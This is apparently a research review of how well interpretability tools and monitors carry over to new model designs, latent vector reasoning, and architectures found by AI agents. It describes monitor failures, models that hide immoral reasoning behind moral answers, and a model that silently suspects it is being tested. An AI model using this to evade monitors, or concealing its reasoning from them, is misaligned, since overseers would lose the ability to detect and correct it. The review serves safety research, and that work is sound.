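A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, with one dictionary for both, so researchers can see which features the models share and which only one has. A developer could use it to look for new behaviour in a redesigned model without knowing in advance what it might be. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply it to models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They had to match up text that the two models split into different tokens, and they reserved part of the dictionary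 for each model because the standard method tends to force features to be shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts transformer, with an ordinary transformer. They found a feature they hadn't known about, which controls gpt-oss-20b's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. But most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a comparison between Llama and Qwen models, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only four of five training runs. They therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which people then check by other means. All the models they compared were transformers, so their results don't show how a crosscoder would perform on a recurrent network.

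### What has no equivalent yet

The largest gap is that none of these studies trained a probe to monitor the recurrent state itself. Afendulev and colleagues leave probing the two kinds of memory to future work, and Paulo and colleagues suggested extracting knowledge from the state in 2024. Until someone probes the state, it will be unclear whether it contains safety-relevant information that a probe on the residual stream misses.

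Circuit tracing has a different problem in mixtures of experts. Researchers usually find out what a component does by changing its output and observing the effect on the answer. But Barez and colleagues point out that changing a vector in one layer can make routers in later layers choose different experts. The answer then reflects both the change itself and the switch of experts, and researchers can't easily separate the two effects. There are also far more possible paths to search, because models can have 256 or more experts per layer.

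### The cost and delay of rebuilding

None of these studies reports all the work needed to rebuild a set of tools, but their dates give some idea of how long it took. Mamba appeared in December 2023. Paulo and colleagues had steering, the tuned lens and probes working on it about four months later, and Wang and colleagues published their SAEs and circuit about ten months after Mamba's release. Young's SAE for the recurrent state appeared in May 2026, two years after Mamba-2.

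These intervals could be shorter. They include months in which few researchers were working on the problem, and a company with a new architecture could start adapting the methods before releasing it. But the researchers mostly studied small models, and methods that needed more changes took longer to appear.

The amount of training also grows when a tool has to cover new components. Wang and colleagues trained 36 SAEs to cover every layer of two models with fewer than 200 million parameters each. Young's method needs a separate dictionary for each head (one of several parallel units within a recurrent layer), so three layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter model, with 16 heads each, required 48 dictionaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations to compare the middle layers of two models, and a developer would have to repeat this for each successor. Nearly three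 years after the smallest Mamba model was released, Nagaraj and colleagues found no robust public SAE for its middle layers and had to train their own.

Suppose a tool takes four months to rebuild and the developer deploys each new architecture immediately. If the architecture changes once a year, the tool is missing for a third of the time, and if it changes every four months, the tool is never ready before its architecture is replaced. The developer could avoid this by holding each model back until its tools were ready, or by rebuilding them faster. Simple probes might take only days to rebuild, but methods that require somebody to discover a new kind of memory and learn how to read it are much more likely to fall behind.

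### Why success may be harder on a design found by search

People designed all the alternatives in these experiments and borrowed heavily from transformers. The models also learned from similar text. Pythia and the Mamba model that Wang and colleagues compared had the same training data and tokenizer, which helped isolate the effect of architecture but also made matching features more likely. Most importantly, nearly every method that worked right away reads the residual stream, which all these networks keep.

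An automated search for efficiency might keep it too, because it makes deep networks easier to train. But if the search replaced it with a more efficient arrangement, the methods would lose what lets them transfer to other architectures. A developer could still train a probe on any vector in the new network, but would first have to work out which vectors mattered.

Differences between human designs already cause such difficulties. RecurrentGemma, one of the hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested, stores its state as a vector instead of a matrix of keys and values, so their test for retrieval by key has no direct counterpart there. The tuned lens depends on a smaller detail, the point at which a network normalises its vectors. It suits Mamba and RWKV because, like modern transformers, they normalise a vector before each layer processes it. The original 2017 transformer normalised the vector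 after adding each layer's output to it, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the tuned lens would suit that design.

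## Experiments on monitoring models that reason in vectors instead of text

A model that reasons in vectors can still be an ordinary transformer, with the same layers and residual stream. A CoT monitor can read only the model's final answer, but probes and the logit lens can still be applied to its vectors. Researchers have trained small models of this kind and measured how much oversight these tools recover.

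### Replacing written steps with hidden states

Most of the experiments build on Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode. The model then uses the final vector at the last position as the next input, without choosing a token. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

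The model learns this in stages. For a maths problem with three steps and two vectors per step, the training examples change as follows:

1. The question, three written steps and the answer.
2. The question, two vectors, the last two written steps and the answer.
3. The question, four vectors, the last written step and the answer.
4. The question, six vectors and the answer.

At every stage the loss covers only the text that remains after the vectors:

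L = −Σ log p(x_i | question, vectors, earlier text),

where x_i is a token of the remaining steps or the answer. No term specifies what the vectors should contain. They only have to help the model predict what comes next, so they need not resemble the sentences they replaced. The stages turned out to be essential. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, a small GPT-2 model that went straight to the last stage scored 14.4%, no better than one that answered immediately (16.5%). With the stages it scored 34.1%. Written reasoning scored 42.9% but took 25 tokens on average instead of about 8.

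Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one network does two tasks. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. The loss has three parts:

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD.

- L_teacher penalises errors in the written steps and the answer.
- L_student penalises errors in the answer that follows the six vectors.
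- L_KD compares the two runs at the colon in "The answer is:". It is the average absolute difference between their activations at that point, across all layers, and only the student's activations move to reduce it.

By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its activations reflect everything it has written. Training the student to match them pushes it towards the same state without writing out the reasoning. When Shen and colleagues removed this third part, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. The full method almost equalled written reasoning on GPT-2 (44.1%), but on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning. The Llama model took 0.27 seconds per problem with the full method and 0.73 with written reasoning.

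Neither Coconut nor CODI assigns a particular reasoning step to a particular vector. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. Increasing Coconut's latent steps to five reduced its accuracy to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical, and they decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no plus or minus signs.

SIM-CoT prevents the collapse with a second network, a decoder that must write out the k-th reasoning step from the k-th vector alone. Its loss is

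L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,<t}),

where z_k is the k-th vector and y_{k,t} is the t-th token of the k-th written step. The errors also adjust the vectors, so each one has to carry its own step. A developer can drop the decoder after training and lose no speed, or keep it as a tool for reading the vectors. On GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above written reasoning. Larger models still paid for the speed. SIM-CoT trailed written reasoning by 2.3 points on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 7.6 points (64.1% against 71.7%) on one with 8 billion.

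### Decoding the vectors

Simple methods can often recover the reasoning steps. Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to CODI's vectors on problems the model had answered correctly. The right intermediate results were among the top five tokens 97.1% of the time when there was one step and 75.0% of the time when there were three.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for whole chains of reasoning. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. In a Coconut model, the logit lens gave 30 as the top token for one vector, 40 for a later one and 70 for one near the end, which are the three results in the textbook solution. The researchers automated the search with a program that worked backwards from the final answer and checked whether each number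 needed for a step appeared among the top ten tokens at an earlier position.

The program found a complete valid solution for 65 to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, when it could also use numbers from the question. For comparison, it searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time. So the top ten tokens were not so varied that any solution would turn up.

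These searches need a known solution, which an overseer usually lacks, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to reconstruct the reasoning from the vectors alone. They took the top number at each vector as the result of a step, guessed which calculation produced it, and tested the guess by changing a number in the question. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the top number at a vector that encodes 10 × 3 should change from 30 to 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could reconstruct and verify a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. The rates for the Llama version were up to 49 percentage points lower.

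Wrong answers were much harder to explain. The GPT-2 model's rate of verified chains was up to 62 points lower on problems it got wrong. This is a problem for oversight, because people most need to read a model's reasoning when something has gone wrong. Failing to reconstruct a chain could still serve as a warning sign, since the answer is then more likely to be wrong.

Longer chains are also harder to read. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on chains of modular arithmetic, in which every step depends on the one before, and found that usually only the last intermediate result of a long chain could be decoded, and occasionally the last two. CODI's accuracy also varied from about 8% to 91% depending on the modulus, with the sharpest drops for prime numbers, where the model could find fewer shortcuts. The model may therefore never have computed some of the missing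 steps. Either way, someone decoding the vectors would see little of how the model reached its result.

In other cases, the vectors hardly affect the answer. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short or skipped it, the models almost always gave the same answers to logic puzzles, while models that wrote their reasoning out needed 47 to 98% of it. This casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' claim that Coconut solves such puzzles by keeping several possible paths open in one vector and gradually eliminating the bad ones. In the original Coconut paper, a version that used a fixed "pause" token instead of vectors did almost as well as Coconut on the harder set of puzzles, scoring 96.6% against 97.0%. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect, and concluded that they act mainly as placeholders while the model relies on shortcuts.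 An overseer could therefore decode a plausible argument from such vectors that had no influence on the answer.

Even on maths problems, where the vectors do matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the chains the study found. They also warn that the good results may come from the training. Both Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may have kept their vectors close to words and numbers. If a model learned latent reasoning during pre-training, its training would do less to keep its steps in that form.

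### Detecting reliance on a planted hint

Detecting misbehaviour is harder than decoding a sum. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had taken its answer from a hint. It compared four versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, one used CODI and one used SIM-CoT. On GSM8k, the version with written reasoning scored 61.9%, CODI 55.5%, SIM-CoT 56.1% and the version that answered immediately 25.5%. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the version that answered immediately did best, at 68.3%, and the one with written reasoning did worst, at 62.9%.

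The hint was a sentence in which the user guessed the answer. To find out whether a model relied on it, the researchers ran each question twice, with and without the hint:

Y = 1 if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it, and Y = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the user hints that the answer is 1020. If the model answers 1020 with the hint and 900 without it, Y is 1. If it answers 1020 both times, Y is 0, because it didn't need the hint. The monitor sees only the run with the hint and has to predict Y.

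The hints were always correct, so the monitor had to distinguish a model that copied the answer from one that worked it out. If the hints had been wrong, the monitor could have caught nearly every case of copying by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because a model would seldom arrive at the same random wrong answer on its own.

The original models were poor subjects for this test. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user supplied the right answer as a hint. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every version to exploit hints, which raised accuracy with a hint to more than 93% and barely changed accuracy without one. They saved copies during fine-tuning to test monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees.

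They then compared four kinds of monitor:

- A simple rule that flags every answer that matches the hint.
- A prompted language model, Qwen3-14B, that reads the written reasoning and judges whether the model used the hint. It needs no labelled examples.
- A language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. It reads the answer along with any written reasoning, or text decoded from the vectors with the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder.
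- A probe, also trained on labelled examples, that reads the model's activations at the answer.

The table gives each monitor's average AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers trained the monitors on GSM8k and ECQA, then tested them without further training on SVAMP (more maths problems) and SIQA (questions about social situations). The GSM8k and ECQA figures come from subtracting the reported changes from the SVAMP and SIQA results, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

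| How the model reasons | Monitor | GSM8k | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Prompted, reads reasoning | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written steps | Fine-tuned, reads reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Fine-tuned, reads answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Fine-tuned, reads logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
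| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, reads answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, reads logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, reads decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | Fine-tuned, reads answer only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

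On GSM8k, monitoring worked almost as well when the model reasoned in vectors instead of text. Probes did about equally well on all four versions, and a monitor that read logit-lens text did nearly as well as one that read real written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well monitoring works depends more on the task and the access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in text or vectors.

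The researchers attribute the effect of the task to how often the written reasoning contradicts the answer. When a model copies the answer to a maths problem from a hint, it often writes down a calculation that leads to a different answer. Its answer contradicted the last step in 79% of the cases where it relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. Common-sense questions leave more room for a plausible justification, and the written reasoning for these failed to mention the chosen answer in only 26% of hint-reliant cases, against 7% of the rest. To test this explanation, the researchers paired each hint-reliant answer with the reasoning from a random other question. This introduced a contradiction, and the fine-tuned monitor's AUC on ECQA rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

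On the common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder began every step with "People" and revealed almost nothing, even though it had been trained to turn each vector into a sentence. Closer supervision of the vectors therefore didn't make the model easier to monitor.

### How far the hint test reassures

The conclusion that reasoning mode matters less holds better for maths than for common-sense questions. On ECQA, the probes' average AUC ranged from 0.78 for SIM-CoT to 0.94 for the version without reasoning. On the new social questions, SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53, barely above chance, while the probe on written reasoning still scored 0.76. The change of questions lowered AUC much more for both latent models than for the other two. A developer who had validated a probe on familiar questions could therefore keep relying on it after it had stopped working, which is the silent failure described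 earlier.

The success on maths is also weak evidence that probes can read hidden reasoning. Probes caught hint-reliance just as well in the model that did no intermediate reasoning, and their decisions depended mostly on the activations at the answer. Copying an answer takes very few steps, but a model that planned complicated sabotage in its vectors might leave no such trace in its final answer, and the overseer would then have to read the plan. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning, probes on the vectors still recovered some of the signal, but less reliably on ECQA than on GSM8k.

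Every monitor that did well on the latent models was trained on examples labelled as hint-reliant or not. Those labels were easy to get by running the model again without the hint, but nobody can label sabotage that easily. The prompted monitor needed no examples and scored 0.88 on written maths reasoning, but the researchers didn't try it on text decoded from vectors. A move to latent reasoning could therefore take away the only kind of monitor that can look for problems nobody has collected examples of.

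Ferreira and colleagues tested one behaviour in one small model, which they had trained to show it. They did not test larger or looped models.

### Which latent step to monitor

Where a monitor reads the vectors also matters. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small Coconut-style model on social situations that each came with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The training used two special tokens. The first was meant to make the model reason immorally but give a moral answer, and adding the second was meant to make the answer immoral too. After training, 91.7% of answers were moral with the first token alone, and 87.6% were immoral with both.

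Ramjee trained a probe on each of the six latent vectors to distinguish inputs containing both tokens from inputs containing only the second. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish inputs with only the first token from inputs with neither, whose answers looked alike. The AUC was 0.951 for the first vector and fell at every step, reaching 0.651 at the sixth. A developer who read only the last vector before the answer, as the most natural summary of the reasoning, would have missed most of the difference.

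However, the first token was present on only one side of each comparison. A probe that had learned to recognise only traces of that token would also have passed the test, and those traces might also fade from one vector to the next. The experiment shows that the choice of step can determine whether a probe works, but it is weaker evidence that probes can detect immoral reasoning. It also concerns deliberate concealment, which is a separate problem.

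### Looped and full-bandwidth models

Looped transformers don't produce a neat series of vectors that replace written steps, but a researcher can see what one would predict after any pass through the loop by stopping there and sending the current vector through the final layers.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues tried this and the logit lens on Geiping and colleagues' looped model. They found only limited evidence of readable intermediate steps in arithmetic problems, and a vector's readability depended heavily on its layer in the loop and the decoding method. This fits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning, because Geiping's model learned to loop during pre-training rather than by compressing written solutions. A tool that works well on CODI may therefore work poorly on designs that people, or an AI system, would train from scratch for efficiency.

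Full-bandwidth transformers feed a vector back with each token. Applying the logit lens to that vector only gives the model's scores for the next token, which the developer already has. Those scores might show that the model nearly chose another word, but the developer would need a probe or some richer method of translation to read any other information the vector carries to the next step.

Better lenses may help with both designs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described the J++ lens, which estimates how small changes to an intermediate vector affect what the model later produces. Unlike the logit lens, it doesn't assume that the middle layers already use the output format. In Anthropic's tests on intermediate reasoning, it recovered the relevant concepts more reliably than earlier versions, although the researchers present the work as preliminary. The lens still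 outputs a list of tokens, so an overseer has to guess how they fit together.

### Translating vectors into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce whole passages instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to read. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the vector. Training minimises the average squared error

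‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error, so it has to put as much of the vector's content as possible into words.

Nobody needs to label what the vectors mean, which is a great advantage over the monitors in the hint test. But the error doesn't measure whether the description is readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each vector, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the vectors after training on the summaries alone, and 60 to 80% after the full training.

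The descriptions have proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. NLAs also revealed cases where the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so. To check the descriptions more directly, the researchers edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the change back into a vector and added it to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

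The main weakness is that the verbaliser makes things up. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

An NLA could in principle read the vectors of a model like CODI, but the researchers trained theirs on vectors from ordinary text. The vectors that a model feeds back to itself may look quite different, so the training would have to include them. Invented details would also be much harder to spot, because a latent step has no source passage to check them against. Changing the question and seeing whether the description changes accordingly, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with sums, might be a partial substitute.

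An NLA that explains 80% of the variation could leave out a plan that accounts for only 1% of it, and training would barely penalize the omission. Both of the NLA's networks start as copies of the model they explain, so a developer has to train a new pair for each new model.

Anthropic increasingly needs tools that read activations directly, even though its models still write out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so text monitors may miss more. Over the year to December 2026, the team moved much of its effort from explaining networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey argues that the decline of text monitoring makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read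 activations. These tools can currently supplement a monitor that reads the chain of thought, but they would have to replace it if a redesign moved all the reasoning into vectors.

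## What AI agents that design architectures are set to optimise

AI agents already design neural networks, though only small ones, and several groups have published the scores they used to choose between designs. These records are the closest available test of the efficiency argument because they show which properties real searches score and what happens to the properties they leave out.

### The ASI-ARCH loop

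*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models propose, train and analyse new architectures without human help. The system searches for better forms of linear attention, which, like Mamba, uses a running state of fixed size. The computation in linear attention therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than to its square as in standard attention. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

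Each round has four steps:

1. An agent called the Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far and modifies it, with four others from the top 50 as examples. It writes the code and the reason for the change together. Automated checks then reject proposals that repeat old ideas or contain serious errors, such as letting a token see later ones.
2. The Engineer trains a model with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens and tests it. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and tries to fix it.
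3. The Analyzer compares the result with those of closely related designs to work out which change made the difference.
4. The system stores the score and the analysis, looks up relevant ideas in a database that summarises about 100 papers, and passes all this to the Researcher for the next round.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 played these roles in 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and reported 105 as state of the art. At that size, all 105 beat Gated DeltaNet, a stronger human design, in both training loss and average accuracy. The gains were less uniform when they trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters. The best finalist beat DeltaNet's average accuracy by 0.97 percentage points and the weakest by 0.07, while Mamba-2 beat it by 0.34.

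### What the score contains

ASI-ARCH ranks designs by

Fitness = ⅓ · [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + LLM_judge],

where Δ_loss and Δ_benchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The sigmoid function σ squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1, so that a huge gain on one measure can't dominate. The last term is a mark from a language model that considers the design's complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty. It gives a mark s from 1 to 10, which the system converts to (s − 1)/9. Raising the mark from 5 to 8 therefore adds 3/9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.11 to the fitness.

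After about 900 experiments, most of the top designs were on the flat part of the sigmoid, where further gains in loss or accuracy hardly changed the score. This gave the judge's mark relatively more weight, as the researchers had intended. A developer could have added monitorability to the judge's criteria, but Xu and colleagues don't list it among them, and they don't print the judge's prompt. The Researcher's prompt does include a request for "clean, readable code". Readable code shows which operations a network performs, but not what the network learns to do with them.

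The reward for novelty may even work against existing probes and SAEs, which people fitted to earlier designs.

### Four other searches

Genesys, which Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) present in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, redesigns the block of code that a language model repeats at every layer. Its agents treat each block as a tree of smaller units. They can replace one unit or combine units from two designs, such as Mamba-2 and GPT. One language model proposes a change, another reviews it, and others write and check the code. The fitness of a block B is its average performance on M tasks at K model sizes:

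F(B) = (1/MK) · Σ_i Σ_j Perf(B, D_i, S_j),

where D_i is a task and S_j a size. Genesys trained 1,062 new designs with 14 to 350 million parameters, and the best ones beat comparable transformer and Mamba-2 models on six of nine benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues do call their tree of designs "interpretable", but they mean that people can compare the parts of one design with those of another.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler loop, autoresearch, in 2026. An agent edits a single training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's validation bits per byte (BPB) fall. BPB is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, formalised the loop as reinforcement learning. In their algorithm the reward for a completed run is

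r = BPB_best − BPB_new,

and their formal definition adds a bonus for efficient use of compute. That definition also has the wrong sign, so taken literally it would reward the agent for making the model worse. Their bonus for novelty is largest for edits that closely resemble old ones. The paper is useful as a description of the loop, but its experimental results deserve little weight.

The search objectives in *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) come closest to those in the efficiency argument. This benchmark builds on Karpathy's setup, but each search minimises one of nine costs. These are the number of parameters; the tokens, updates, time, computation or memory needed for training; and the memory per request or the response time for short or long prompts. Formally, an agent looks for the program p that minimises

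Target_j(p), subject to BPB(p) < 1.05 and Resources_j(p) < b_j,

where b_j is a set of limits on other costs. An agent that minimises parameters, for instance, can't use more computation per token than the original program. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra ran most of the searches, usually with 100 experiments each and ten minutes of training per experiment.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes the longest-running agent, a single language model that worked on improving an image classifier for about ten weeks. It tested roughly 100 changes one at a time and kept only those that raised validation accuracy. Accuracy on the first dataset rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, and the first change accounted for four-fifths of the gain. People set the research question and stepped in nine times, for instance to give the agent access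 to the literature or move it to a harder dataset.

| System | Score | Constraints | What agents can edit | Term for interpretability or monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | Loss, benchmark accuracy and a language model's mark | Cost below the square of text length; no access to later tokens; training at least half as fast as DeltaNet | One type of layer, with fixed inputs, outputs and width | None among the stated criteria |
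| Genesys | Average benchmark performance | Stable training; no access to later tokens; reasonable computation | The repeated block, whose output must have the same shape as its input | None in the score or validity checks |
| autoresearch | BPB | Five minutes of training; fixed data and evaluation | One training script, including the model | None in the reward |
| Auto-Research Arena | One of nine costs | BPB below 1.05; limits on other costs; correctness checks | Architecture, optimiser, training schedule and inference code | None |
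| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | Image classification accuracy | Limits on parameters and compute; no attention between image positions | Model code and training settings | None |

None of these scores measures how well people can understand or monitor the finished model. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), agents design small networks for 17 tasks, and the system selects them on validation performance alone. Some of the papers address safety, but only by containing the agent that does the research. Jain and colleagues, for example, give their agent no network access and log every edit for people to review. Those precautions would not reveal that a new design had made a probe useless.

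The omission confirms that real searches leave oversight out of the score, at least in published work. It is understandable, since nobody would deploy models this small in a role that needed monitoring.

### Which designs won

Most of the best ASI-ARCH designs send information along several parallel paths and use learned gates to control how much each path contributes. The most accurate finalist combines local paths with DeltaNet's long-range memory, and its gates are independent, so both kinds of path can stay fully active. Gates and convolutions were more common among the 105 winners than among the other designs. Exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, were rare.

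The residual stream almost certainly survived, because the agents could rewrite only the layer and had to preserve its inputs, outputs and vector width. A developer could therefore train new probes and SAEs in the usual places. Tools that read the inside of a layer would need more work. For example, Young's SAE for the recurrent state would cover only the DeltaNet path and miss the others. Human researchers, not the agents, removed the attention patterns that some tools rely on when they ruled out standard attention before the search began.

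Genesys protects the residual stream less well. A block must return vectors of the same shape as those it receives, but the validity checks don't stop it from overwriting the incoming vector instead of adding to it. If a block did overwrite it, an old probe would still return a score for the result.

The agents in Auto-Research Arena had more freedom, and some of them arrived at looped transformers when told to minimise parameters. The original program had eight separate layers. In the new design, one stored layer runs eight times:

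u = h + α_ℓ · Attn(h), then h = u + β_ℓ · MLP(u),

where h is the residual stream, ℓ counts the passes from 0 to 7, and α_ℓ and β_ℓ are learned numbers that control how much each pass adds. The equations omit normalisation and a few smaller components. This example comes from a search with a looser quality limit, a BPB of 2.0.

This model made eight passes both before and after looping was added, so its opaque serial depth must have stayed about the same, and looping didn't give it more room for hidden reasoning. The search rewarded the agents for storing fewer weights, and the limit on computation discouraged them from adding passes. They could still add passes within that limit by making the layers narrower, since each pass would then take less computation.

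Another search for fewer parameters merged three tables of token vectors into one, so the model used the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. The same kind of sharing made the lens misleading in Mamba's earliest layers, so even a small saving in parameters can affect a tool.

The most extreme result came from minimising the memory that a model keeps for each request. After 2,048 tokens, the original program kept 33,790 KiB and the best one kept 1 KiB, or four bits per token. That isn't enough to record which tokens the model has processed, so it must discard most of the earlier text. It still met the quality limit, presumably because most words can be predicted from nearby ones. A tool that examined this model's attention cache for information about earlier text would find almost nothing.

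A search can also make models less efficient. ASI-ARCH's five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. Two-thirds of the score measured prediction quality, and efficiency was only one of several things the judge considered. The objective a developer sets matters more than any general tendency of searches to favour speed.

### Whether the text channel survived

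All the language models in these studies still produced ordinary tokens, partly because of some rules that the researchers introduced for other reasons. For example, ASI-ARCH stops any training run that takes more than twice as long as the baseline. Models that feed their own vectors back in as input usually have to train one token at a time, so they would probably exceed this limit even if the agents could build them.

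In the three Auto-Research Arena searches that minimise memory or response time, the evaluator also checks that the model makes nearly the same predictions when it receives a text one token at a time as when it processes the whole text at once. The check exists to catch faulty inference code, but it also discourages one kind of latent reasoning, because a design that passed a hidden vector from one step to the next only while generating text would probably fail.

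These experiments can't show whether agents would preserve a useful chain of thought, because none of the models wrote one. The searches scored the models on predicting text or answering short benchmark questions. Making a model better at reasoning in writing would not have raised its score, but letting it do more computation before each token could have. If a company scored larger models the same way, its agents would have a mild incentive to move reasoning out of the text.

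### What happens to a property that the score leaves out

No study tracked monitorability during a search, but Chen and colleagues tracked other properties that agents were not told to preserve. They took programs that agents had already optimised for one target and had agents optimise them for another, without requiring the agents to keep the first gain.

| First target, then second | Change in the second target | Change in the first target |
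|---|---|---|
| Parameters, then computation per token | 33.7% less | None |
| Computation per token, then response time | 87.5% less | None |
| Parameters, then training time | 21.1% less | 24.6% more parameters |

The agents kept all of the first gain in two of the three cases. In the third, they gave up part of it because a larger model trained to the required quality sooner. The toy model of selection predicts this pattern. Three selected examples with one search each can't show how often agents give up part of an earlier gain, and nobody knows whether monitorability would behave more like the first two cases or the third.

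The results differed for properties with a fixed limit. When one type of search minimised parameters with BPB limits of 1.02, 1.05 and 2.0, the best models had BPBs of 1.0195, 1.0497 and 1.9963, each just under its limit. The best model had 0.69 million parameters at the 2.0 limit, compared with 18.9 million at 1.05. A minimum level of monitorability might work the same way, in which case the winning design would probably be close to the minimum.

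The image agent's record suggests that agents may not recheck old results when conditions change. The agent had tuned its training settings on a small dataset and carried them over to a harder one, where three of the earlier decisions were wrong. It began retesting them only after a person told it to. An agent that doesn't recheck its own settings seems unlikely to recheck somebody else's probe unless it is instructed to.

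However, instructions can change an agent's behaviour considerably. In the first phase, only 5% of this agent's proposals changed the model's code, and the rest adjusted settings. After Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers, permission to edit code, and instructions to ground its ideas in the literature, the figure rose to 76%. They conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability. They changed several things at once, so they can't say which had the most effect.

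### How far this is from self-redesign

In all these experiments, a large model designed a small one. GPT-6 Astra started from a language model with 50 million parameters and searched for better programs, while its own architecture stayed the same. *AutoResearch-RL* describes an agent whose weights change as it learns from its experiments, but which does not alter its own layers. People chose the starting design, the score to optimise and the parts the agents could edit.

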